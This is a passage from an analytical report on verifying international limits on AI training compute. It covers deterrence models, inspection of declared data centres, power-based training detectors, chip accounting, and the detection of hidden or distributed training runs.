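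Governments could stop this clock by limiting the growth of computing power as well. *Additional research for Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan piles up "dry tinder", meaning chips that a government could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. A reply under the post defends restricting algorithms while letting the number of chips grow, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. A fixed number of hidden chips also matters less as the lawful stock grows. But a government that breaks out openly, or secretly misuses its declared chips, can use the whole stock, and Gan's model shows how much that speeds it up.

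### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

A 32% chance of detection also means that a government that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause has a 68% chance of success. Inspectors would need about 31 months on average to find the violation, but they have only 12. A 32% chance is enough to deter only because the violator has more to lose than to gain.

Preventing most breakouts takes much more monitoring than deterrence does. For a 90% chance of detection within 12 months, inspectors need ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the minimum for deterrence. In Gan's example, this would cost each country 5.2, but neither would pay more than 1.5. The most monitoring they would pay for at the start gives a detection probability of about 49%, so even though both want an agreement, they wouldn't buy enough to catch a typical cheat.

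The difference matters if one government might have misjudged the other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival's leaders want control so badly that they will cheat regardless. The chance of a successful breakout is then nearly 7% if monitoring is just strong enough to deter a normal government, and 1% if monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting cheating. The acceptable risk depends on what the breakout could do, and many governments would think 7% far too high if the rival could gain a permanent military advantage.

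### Testing the payoffs

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control and that the other national values are illustrative too. Putting different values into the same formulas changes the result considerably:

| Change to the example | Detection needed at the start | Most that both would pay for | How long the agreement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 49% | To month 18.9 |
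| Control is worth 8 instead of 4 | 50% | 61% | To about month 11 |
| The leader gets 55% of control in a race | 38% | 47% | To month 10.8 |
| Every catastrophe risk is half as large | 50% | 37% | It can't start |

Halving the risks makes racing less frightening, so countries gain less by cooperating and have more reason to cheat. The same happens if only one of the two governments sees the risks as halved. Monitoring would then have to cost about a third less for an agreement to start. If control were worth only 2, countries would gain no more from a secret advance than from complying, so inspectors would be unnecessary.

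Much higher risks can also make the agreement unworkable. In the more dangerous scenario on which Gan bases the physical model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes a race more survivable after about six months, and the agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

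The payoff of 3.2 for a successful breakout is also questionable. It rests on the assumption that a follower gains full strategic control by overtaking a leader that is standing still. But in Gan's own simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The payoff makes sense only if the follower can use a temporary lead decisively, for example to disable the leader's programme.

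In the model, findings are also always true and public, and the other country always responds in time. With the monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start, the agreement fails if the chance of an effective response is below about 65%. North Korea and Syria give reason to doubt that governments would respond effectively even that often, although a country facing a direct rival has much more at stake than most members of a large treaty.

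Finally, Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring as its cost, and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman emphasise, that inspectors learn things that would help an attacker. After paying for the minimum monitoring, each country is about 0.64 better off at the start of the pause than in a race. If revealing secrets to inspectors would harm either country by more than that, it would refuse.

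## Checking declared data centres

Suppose a government has declared a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and promised not to use it for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a run would take about 800 chip-years, less than 1% of what the site can do in a year. Inspectors have to find out whether one has taken place, and the government will admit them only if it expects them to leave without its models, data or military secrets. They start from the operator's declaration, count the chips, look for tampering, test what the chips computed, and follow up any discrepancies.

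### Declaring and counting the chips

A useful declaration lists every chip by type, serial number and position, and every large job by the chips and hours it used. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, operators would declare their chips' workloads. The treaty's technical body would check these declarations by coordinating re-runs of the declared jobs. The checks would vary with how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security.

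Counting chips requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology route in which inspectors visit the site, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so a site with 100,000 of them has about 12,500 servers. If an inspector takes two minutes to scan the labels in one server, ten inspectors can cover the site in just over five working days. Cameras and seals can then keep the count valid between visits, and inspectors can recheck a random sample.

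In the high-technology route, inspectors estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to messages. Several servers around the world each send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 km away. Inspectors don't have to enter the building, and they learn only roughly where the chip is. But anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against key extraction.

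*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", limited mainly by the labour it takes and the gaps between visits. It also describes an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, whose top level adds destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. They say that level isn't feasible yet. The two judgements are compatible, because inspectors can already count chips but can't yet reliably determine what a hostile operator has done with them.

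Inspectors could save work by ignoring sites with too few chips for a large run. Scher and Thiergart warn that this would encourage a violator to split the run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. (Finding sites that nobody has declared is a separate problem.)

### Looking for tampering

An operator could leave the right number of chips in place but alter them, for example by changing the low-level software that inspectors rely on for records. Inspectors can seal the server cases, watch them with cameras and remove a random sample of chips for closer examination.

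Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software. If it worked perfectly, inspectors could trust a chip's own record of what it had done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Chip companies rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and they can't repair some kinds of flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

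The supplier may also be untrustworthy. American inspectors would have reason to doubt a chip designed and made in China, and Chinese inspectors would have the same doubts about an American one. Scanning a sample of chips and comparing them with the published design might help, but Baker and colleagues say this still needs research.

### Shavit's snapshots and training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which predates most of this work, proposes a way to check training runs after the event. (Chinchilla is a language model that the company DeepMind trained in 2022.) Under this design, the chips, the developer and the inspectors must each perform a task.

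Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, which inspectors can retrieve later. The developer keeps a training record detailed enough to show how those weights were produced, with information such as the data, the settings and copies of the weights from intermediate stages. Inspectors choose chips at random, retrieve the snapshots and ask the developer for the record that explains each one. A snapshot without a record suggests hidden training. If there is a record, it should show how much computation went into the model.

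Inspectors can test the record by repeating parts of the training. They load the weights from one intermediate stage, train the model on the declared data and check whether the resulting weights approximately match those recorded at the next stage. If a record has 1,000 stages and the developer has falsified 5% of them, a random sample of 59 stages has about a 95% chance of including at least one false stage. For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating those 59 stages takes about 47 chip-years, or a month on roughly 570 H100s. The developer won't want to hand its data and weights to a foreign government, so the repetition has to take place on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides accept as accurate and secure.

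Several of the design's assumptions remain unmet:

- The operator must be unable to stop the chips from saving honest snapshots, which requires better hardware security than current chips have.
- A developer must be unable to invent a record that passes the tests. Shavit treats this as an open research problem, and Baker and colleagues still do.
- Both governments must agree on a trusted cluster.
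- Inspectors must know where the chips are, since they can't sample the ones they don't know about.

The design's main advantage is that inspectors can detect a violation after it happens. A nuclear inspector can discover months later that plutonium is missing, but a training run uses up no material that could later be found missing. Shavit's snapshots would create a lasting record that chips don't otherwise keep.

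### How many chips to sample

Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to sample 771 chips a year at a site with 100,000 chips to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The number depends on how fast the violator's chips work. At the 40% efficiency assumed so far, the run occupies 800 chips for a year, and inspectors who sampled 771 chips would almost certainly find one. If the chips somehow worked at their full rated speed, the run would need only about 320, and their chance of finding one would still be over 90%.

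The IAEA's sampling formula also works for chips if misused chips replace emptied containers. The table assumes that a check always reveals whether someone has misused the chip.

| Chips misused, out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 20,568 |
| 100 | 26% | 2,277 |
| 800 | 91% | 288 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 230 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 24 |

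With 300 checks, inspectors have an even chance of finding at least one misused chip if a violator misuses about 230, and a 90% chance if it misuses about 770. Using only 230 H100s, the violator would need almost three and a half years to finish the run, and inspectors would return before then. If a check reveals misuse only half the time, the violator can misuse about twice as many chips at the same risk of being caught.

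A short run on many chips is easy to detect eventually but harder to detect in time. In the earlier example of a 29-day run on 10,000 chips, inspectors have 19 days to find the run. If they spread 300 checks evenly over the year, about 16 fall within those 19 days and give an 81% chance of detection. That is enough to deter a government unless it would gain more than about four times as much from success as it would lose if caught.

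This kind of sampling is cheap. Even if every check destroyed a $30,000 chip, 288 checks would cost about $8.6 million, or roughly 0.3% of the value of the site's chips. The main difficulty is designing a check that reveals misuse.

### Six ways to learn what the chips did

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three rely on technology and three on people.

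| Layer | What it observes | What it could expose | What both sides must trust | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Code, data and results | Nearly everything, unless encryption protects it | The chip's designer, factory and software | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips or servers | Models and users' requests | The taps and the computers that analyse their data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
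| Physical sensors, plus re-running of jobs | Power use, heat, electromagnetic signals | Activity levels, plus the code and data of re-run jobs | The sensors and a trusted cluster | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Secrets outside the agreed scope | The reporting channel and the promise of protection | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews | Employees' answers | Secrets, if questions stray | The interviewers | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
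| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, computer break-ins | Whatever the agencies find | For third countries, the accuser's evidence | Established practice, but effectiveness is unclear |

Security features in the chips would allow the most precise checks. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and a limited version of this already exists as open-source software. Taps and sensors are less precise because they only observe the chips from outside, but operators can add some of them to existing chips. The greatest precision may require a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

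Even a 1% gap in the accounts could hide a forbidden run at this site. Baker and colleagues accept that taps and sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a violation still takes a lot of computing.

They call the layers "largely independent", but I think that overstates the independence of the technical ones. Taps and sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster, so a single flaw there could defeat both.

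The layers that rely on people work best when many people have to know the secret. If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that somebody does is about 64%. With ten people it is 18%. A government would choose the most loyal staff it could find, so the real chance could be far lower.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can often make up for missing technology. A government that lets inspectors walk the halls, read the logs and question the staff can reach an agreement sooner than one that insists on remote monitoring, but the inspectors see more. A secure processor beside each AI chip might reduce how much they need to see. It could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart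 estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Some versions of these processors would also stop a chip from running a forbidden job. This adds control to verification, and a government might fear that a rival could use that control to shut down its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

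### Testing a claim that chips only run finished models

An operator may claim that its chips only do inference. Inspectors could test this by limiting how much data the chips can exchange. This works because chips training a large model together have to share their adjustments to the weights, while a chip answering questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside.

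If a group of chips produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, it needs to send out 0.4 megabytes a second. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to send over a link of that speed. In ordinary training, chips exchange adjustments every few seconds. Inspectors could check the cables and the link speed without seeing the operator's code.

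The limit wouldn't stop training inside one group. At the usual efficiency, 128 H100s would need about six years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but only seven and a half months for one of 10²⁴, the lower compute threshold Ord suggests for some models. Developers are also finding ways to train with much less communication. A thousandfold cut would shrink the 23 days to about half an hour, so governments would have to review the limit regularly.

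Inference can be part of training, because developers can refine a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. A site that only runs models could secretly produce these attempts for a training run elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three countermeasures. Chips could prove that approved calculations account for more than 95% of their work. Operators could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that updated weights don't last long enough to be useful. Inspectors could recompute the site's outputs to check that very little hidden data leaves with them.

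The essay argues that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. But 5% of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips is still 5,000 chip-years each year. That may be too little for a developer who wants to compete at the frontier, but it is six times what a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes.

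Another approach is to record all data traffic into and out of the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspectors' equipment timestamps this traffic and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator must later show, on request, that its declared jobs produced the traffic with that hash. A secretly trained model is of little use until somebody sends its weights out or uses it to answer requests, and either would create traffic that doesn't match the declared jobs. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

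Inspectors can audit the traffic by re-running a random sample of jobs, weighted by chip time. If they re-run 300 jobs and all 300 match, they can be 95% confident that false declarations cover less than 1% of the declared chip time. That isn't enough at this site, where 1% is 1,000 chip-years. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 matching re-runs. Even an honestly declared job may not match exactly, because chips may round and add in a different order, so the same model given the same question can produce slightly different numbers on a second run. Engineers would have to remove these differences or agree on how much to allow.

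The operator could also install chips that can't train AI models at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* notes a growing market for chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient for the main stage of training, but a determined government might still use them for it, so a treaty would need chips designed specifically to prevent training.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

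Managed access lets a host cover equipment that has nothing to do with the agreement. This is less useful in a data centre, where the weights and code that the host wants to hide are also the evidence. A test therefore has to use the secret data without showing it to the inspectors.

The two sides of an inspection can limit what it reveals by restricting its output. Suppose a trusted cluster holds the model and the training record, and reports only "pass" or "fail" for each check, which is one bit of information. A terabyte of weights contains about eight trillion bits, so even 10,000 reports a day would take about two million years to carry that much. But a one-bit answer can still be sensitive, such as the answer to "Can this model find flaws in naval software?", so the two sides have to agree on the kinds of question as well as the length of the answers.

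Confidential computing can enforce such limits inside a chip, provided the chip itself is secure. Each party encrypts its data so that only one approved program, on specified hardware, can read it. Both sides can examine the program beforehand, and the chip signs the result to confirm that this program produced it. The host can keep its model weights secret from the inspectors, and the inspectors can keep their test questions secret so that the host cannot prepare the model for them.

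Neutral equipment would use a design that both sides have examined. The design would be as simple as possible and preferably published. The host would take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden transmitters, and the inspectors would check that nobody had altered the rest. If the two sides can't agree on any processor, an optical splitter can send the same signal to a computer belonging to each of them. The splitter has no electronics, so it is harder to hide functions in it.

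Under joint custody, the inspectors and the host share control of the trusted cluster. The inspectors supply the computers, operate them and guard them against interference. The host controls the surrounding room, supervises the operators, blocks radio signals and checks everything that leaves. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware completely. Each could still bribe the other's guards, but Baker and colleagues point out that a developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

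### What tests on real hardware have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted confidential computing with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. They used it to run confidential safety evaluations of AI models. The pilot suggests that cooperating organisations can use the technology, but it didn't test it against a government trying to break into its own chips.

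Researchers have made more progress in recognising training from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He taught a detector to recognise declared work (answering requests and idling) and flag anything else. He then disguised training in five ways.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained disguised training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, though Kimpson counted as detected 47 episodes in which an alarm was already on when the training began. When an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was three seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

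At that rate, a site with 100,000 such sensors would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. For the site to have only ten a day, each sensor could give a false alarm only once every 27 years. Inspectors could do better by looking at many chips together. If each chip is in false alarm 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, about 100 chips will be in alarm at any moment, give or take about 10. A forbidden run on 800 chips would stand out. But false alarms may not be independent, since a software update could change the behaviour of every chip at once. When Kimpson trained a detector on a few minutes of one day's work, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

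The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a permitted kind of job, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly, so inspectors know something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any increase in false alarms. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. Those tests should include training that closely resembles the permitted work, because a faulty monitor may still catch more obvious training.

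In other tests in 2026, researchers used labelled examples to teach detectors to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from the electrical current with 97% accuracy on kinds of model their detector hadn't seen, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with measurements from inside nine types of chip. Against one disguise that the detectors hadn't been taught, detection fell to 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's study and 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98% with an additional test. Kimpson's five disguises didn't include this one.

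Detectors may also work poorly on equipment other than that used to develop them. Kimpson tested two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every interval in which the chip was only reading users' requests. The other raised few such false alarms but completely missed the hardest of the three runs.

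These results are encouraging, but they are only laboratory demonstrations. Kimpson's model ran on a single chip and had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The disguises didn't adapt to his detector, whereas a government would test its disguises against a copy of the detector before using them. Of the methods in this section, only counting, cameras, log inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research and development.

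### Following up anomalies

An alarm from Kimpson's detector shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared test programs that did no AI work, including some deliberate decoys. It also flagged a run that discarded all its updates and so trained nothing. The cause might be a mistake, a server repair or an urgent job for a customer, so inspectors should first ask the operator for an explanation, as the IAEA does when nuclear material accounts don't balance.

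If the explanation isn't good enough, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome steps: a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on the relevant part of the site, a temporary shutdown of some chips, and partial penalties. For example, inspectors who find an unexplained snapshot on one chip could retrieve the snapshots from every chip connected to it. This would help them distinguish a broken log, which would probably affect one server, from a large training run, which should have left traces on hundreds.

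The draft treaty goes further and requires the operator to turn the chips off if the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods can't provide enough assurance. Inspectors must then keep verifying that the chips are off, which they can do with a power meter. This rule gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, but it also makes false alarms expensive. If an hour of chip time is worth $2, shutting down the whole site costs $4.8 million a day, and a government that expected frequent false alarms would have less reason to sign.

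Inspectors need to keep a running total of small discrepancies across sites. If they count 99,940 chips instead of 100,000 at one site, the missing 60 could do less than a tenth of the forbidden run in a year, and the operator may well have sent them for repair. But if 14 sites are each missing 60 chips, the combined 840 could finish the run within a year. Inspectors therefore have to trace the serial numbers of missing chips across all of a country's sites, even when the shortage at each one looks harmless.

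## Finding undeclared AI computing

Inspectors could account for every hour of every chip in a declared data centre and still know nothing about an undeclared one. The IAEA was in this position in Iraq before 1991. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore sets a separate goal of establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found much more in them about monitoring known chips than about finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

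### Whose permission each method needs

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten ways of catching a violation by whose cooperation they require.

| Class | Who has to cooperate | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody in the suspected country's government | Satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, customs records, financial records, whistleblowers |
| Access-dependent | The suspected government | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
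| Hardware-dependent | Chip makers | Chips that report where they are, chips that report forbidden use |

National technical means are the methods a state uses to monitor another state from outside its territory. Whistleblowers fit this category awkwardly because they aren't technical, but a foreign government can get information from them without the monitored state's permission.

The first class matters most for finding hidden sites, because inspectors can't request access to a site they don't know about, and chips made before an agreement won't report anything. Inspections of chip factories still help, because they show how many chips there are to look for.

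In 2024, Wasil and colleagues thought power measurements might reveal only large violations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter can detect some training hidden among ordinary requests, but somebody has to install the meter, so this helps only at sites inspectors already know about. Researchers have also since become much better at training one model across many small sites, which Wasil and colleagues mentioned only briefly as a means of evasion.

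### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Many small data centres can now work together as one, so finding the large ones isn't enough. The chips, however, all come from a few places. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

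Inspectors could keep a balance much like the one for nuclear material:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed

Suppose factories have made five million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The other 50,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days.

| Share missing | Chips | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
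| 1% | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 0.016% | 800 | 1 year | 10 years |

The share that governments can tolerate is

u = C / (r × T × N)

where C is the size of the forbidden run, r is the useful FLOP per second from one chip, T is the shortest time they want a violator to need, and N is the number of chips made. If they want the run to take at least a year, inspectors can lose track of only one chip in 6,250. If better algorithms then cut the necessary computation to a third, the tolerance falls to about one in 19,000. It also falls as factories make more chips.

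Inspectors could in principle reach this accuracy because chips are separate items with serial numbers, but they would have to count finished chips as they leave the packaging plant. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors might use a factory's floor area or its number of printing machines to estimate its maximum output, but such estimates would not be accurate enough. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 silicon wafers a year, each with room for 60 chips, and 70% of the chips work. Inspectors who think that 69% work will miss 60,000 chips a year.

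Broken chips are another gap in the inventory. Meta reported 419 hardware failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, five million chips in constant use would have nearly 900,000 failures a year. Operators can repair most of these, but writing off one chip for every hundred failures would still remove almost 9,000 chips a year from the inventory. Inspectors would need to collect these chips or watch them being destroyed.

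### Chips that nobody has traced

The balance is far worse for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips, more than a thousand times the one-year tolerance of 800. They treat this figure as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster, and no single violator is likely to hold more than a fraction of it. It includes both smuggled chips and chips that small companies bought lawfully but never publicised, so it isn't an estimate of smuggling.

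Even a known owner may keep its chips in an unknown place. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's own estimate is 46% of computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Customs and bank records could help find undeclared computing. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres can hold, that is a reason to look for the rest. These records work best against private buyers in market economies. A government can pay from a secret budget, and one that makes its own chips doesn't need to import them.

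Companies that own many chips can also rent them to customers they know little about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer could split one training run among several cloud companies and stay below the reporting limit at each. The companies would have to compare their records to notice the split.

### Satellite images, power and cooling

A very large data centre is almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which needs a few thousand construction workers, more land than 450 football pitches and about as much electricity as the population of Seattle. For smaller sites, the best clue is the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat.

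| H100s or equivalent | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Rarely on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from these differences that analysts can still find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't think anyone could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government tried to hide its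 chips.

Searching power records presents the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw that much power day and night. There could be 1,325 to 30,000 data centres similar in size to a site with 1,000 H100s, or larger.

Public searches for data centres show how much analysts can learn from outside, but they don't test whether analysts could find a site its owner wanted to hide. Epoch starts from news, permits and company documents, then checks the details against satellite images. It expects to miss some obscure sites, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports, and says the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center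 Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish.

A hidden site may be easier to detect during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines sites on the seabed, where heat would rarely reveal them except in very shallow or calm water. However, few factories can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. The paper recommends watching both, and describes an underwater site as a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives. Makers of large chillers and transformers could provide similar clues about sites on land, though they have many more lawful customers.

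### Insiders and suspect sites

A hidden site needs people to buy the chips, install them and keep them running, and any of them could report it. Wasil and colleagues propose protecting and paying those who report a violation, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial crime. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. In 2016, Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who exposed it later shared $83 million in rewards. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting breaches of the export rules on AI chips.

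Whistleblower schemes should work well against companies, but they are much weaker against a government that can listen to its employees' calls and imprison their families. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could hold regular interviews in person, so that employees don't have to find a safe way to make contact. But inspectors can interview only the people they know about, so they may do best to ask for scientists who have suddenly stopped publishing or left a well-known laboratory.

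Inspectors eventually have to visit the buildings that tips and images point to. Suppose they are looking for one hidden site among 10,000 buildings of about the right size, and their screening method wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 buildings. If the method also flags the real site and inspectors can make 20 surprise visits a year, they have about a 20% chance of visiting it in the first year. A second, unrelated method that ruled out nine in ten of the false leads would let them visit every remaining building that year.

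The agreement would have to give inspectors the right to enter undeclared sites. New START's 18 inspections a year are a poor precedent because inspectors could go only to listed bases, although researchers sometimes cite them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no government is publicly known to have demanded one.

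### Training spread over many small sites

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks whether a developer could avoid large buildings. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman simulates a developer that keeps every site just below the registration threshold and connects the sites over ordinary internet lines. Each site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for a while before averaging its changes with the others, so they exchange far less data.

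Rahman allows the developer up to 740 days. At today's pace of progress, any run longer than about four and a half months would lose out to one that started later with better chips and methods. A treaty that slowed progress would make a patient violator more competitive.

Scattered training wastes computation in two ways. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the model has to be small enough to fit in the memory at each site, so the developer trains it for longer than is efficient. Rahman expresses this as

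useful computation = operations performed × η × χ

where η is the share left after the losses from scattering and χ is the share left after the penalty for an undersized model. For the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625. The result is as good a model as a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one place.

| Run, after losses from scattering | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent well-planned run |
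|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A training run scattered across many sites could break the draft treaty's limit for less than $2 million. But at the top end, such a run would need nearly $4 billion of hardware to produce a model that a single data centre could match with about a fifth of the computation.

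The larger figures are extrapolations. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that every site finishes each round on time. The simulation may be too pessimistic in other respects, since that run did better than Rahman's original settings predicted. The conclusion about 10²⁴ FLOP looks safe, but the one about 10²⁶ FLOP looks much less so.

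Rahman adds that a violator in a hurry could far exceed the thresholds in six months. The 34 sites could far exceed the draft treaty's limit in that time, but not 10²⁵ FLOP, because they would complete only about a quarter of their run.

Scattering the chips hides the buildings but not the chip purchases. The 34 sites hold 544 chips, about 0.01% of the five million in the earlier example, so even inspectors who met the one-year tolerance could miss them. The 4,706 sites hold about 75,000, or 1.5%, which inspectors with a reasonably good registry should notice.

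### Measures against scattered training

Rahman rates six countermeasures:

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
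| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Rahman recommends only the last four. Traffic monitoring does badly because the sites would exchange less data than an average American home internet connection can carry, and nearly all of it would be encrypted.

The draft treaty defined a cluster by speed alone, so it didn't cover some sites with slower chips but a great deal of memory, which can train larger models. Rahman proposes also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By the paper's estimate, this would force a violator to use about five times as many sites for the same quality of model and add roughly 50% to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The added cost may not deter a government with $31 million to spend, but every extra site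 needs equipment, premises and repairs, which give inspectors more chances to detect the violation.

A registry would do more, but chips already in use generally can't prove where they are, so they will remain a gap until they wear out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on governments to find and register a very large share of existing chips when the agreement starts. It also argues that a violator could never keep all its technicians quiet across tens of thousands of sites. This is persuasive for a huge network, but a small, trusted team could look after 34 sites, or even 170, and the technicians needn't know what the machines are for.

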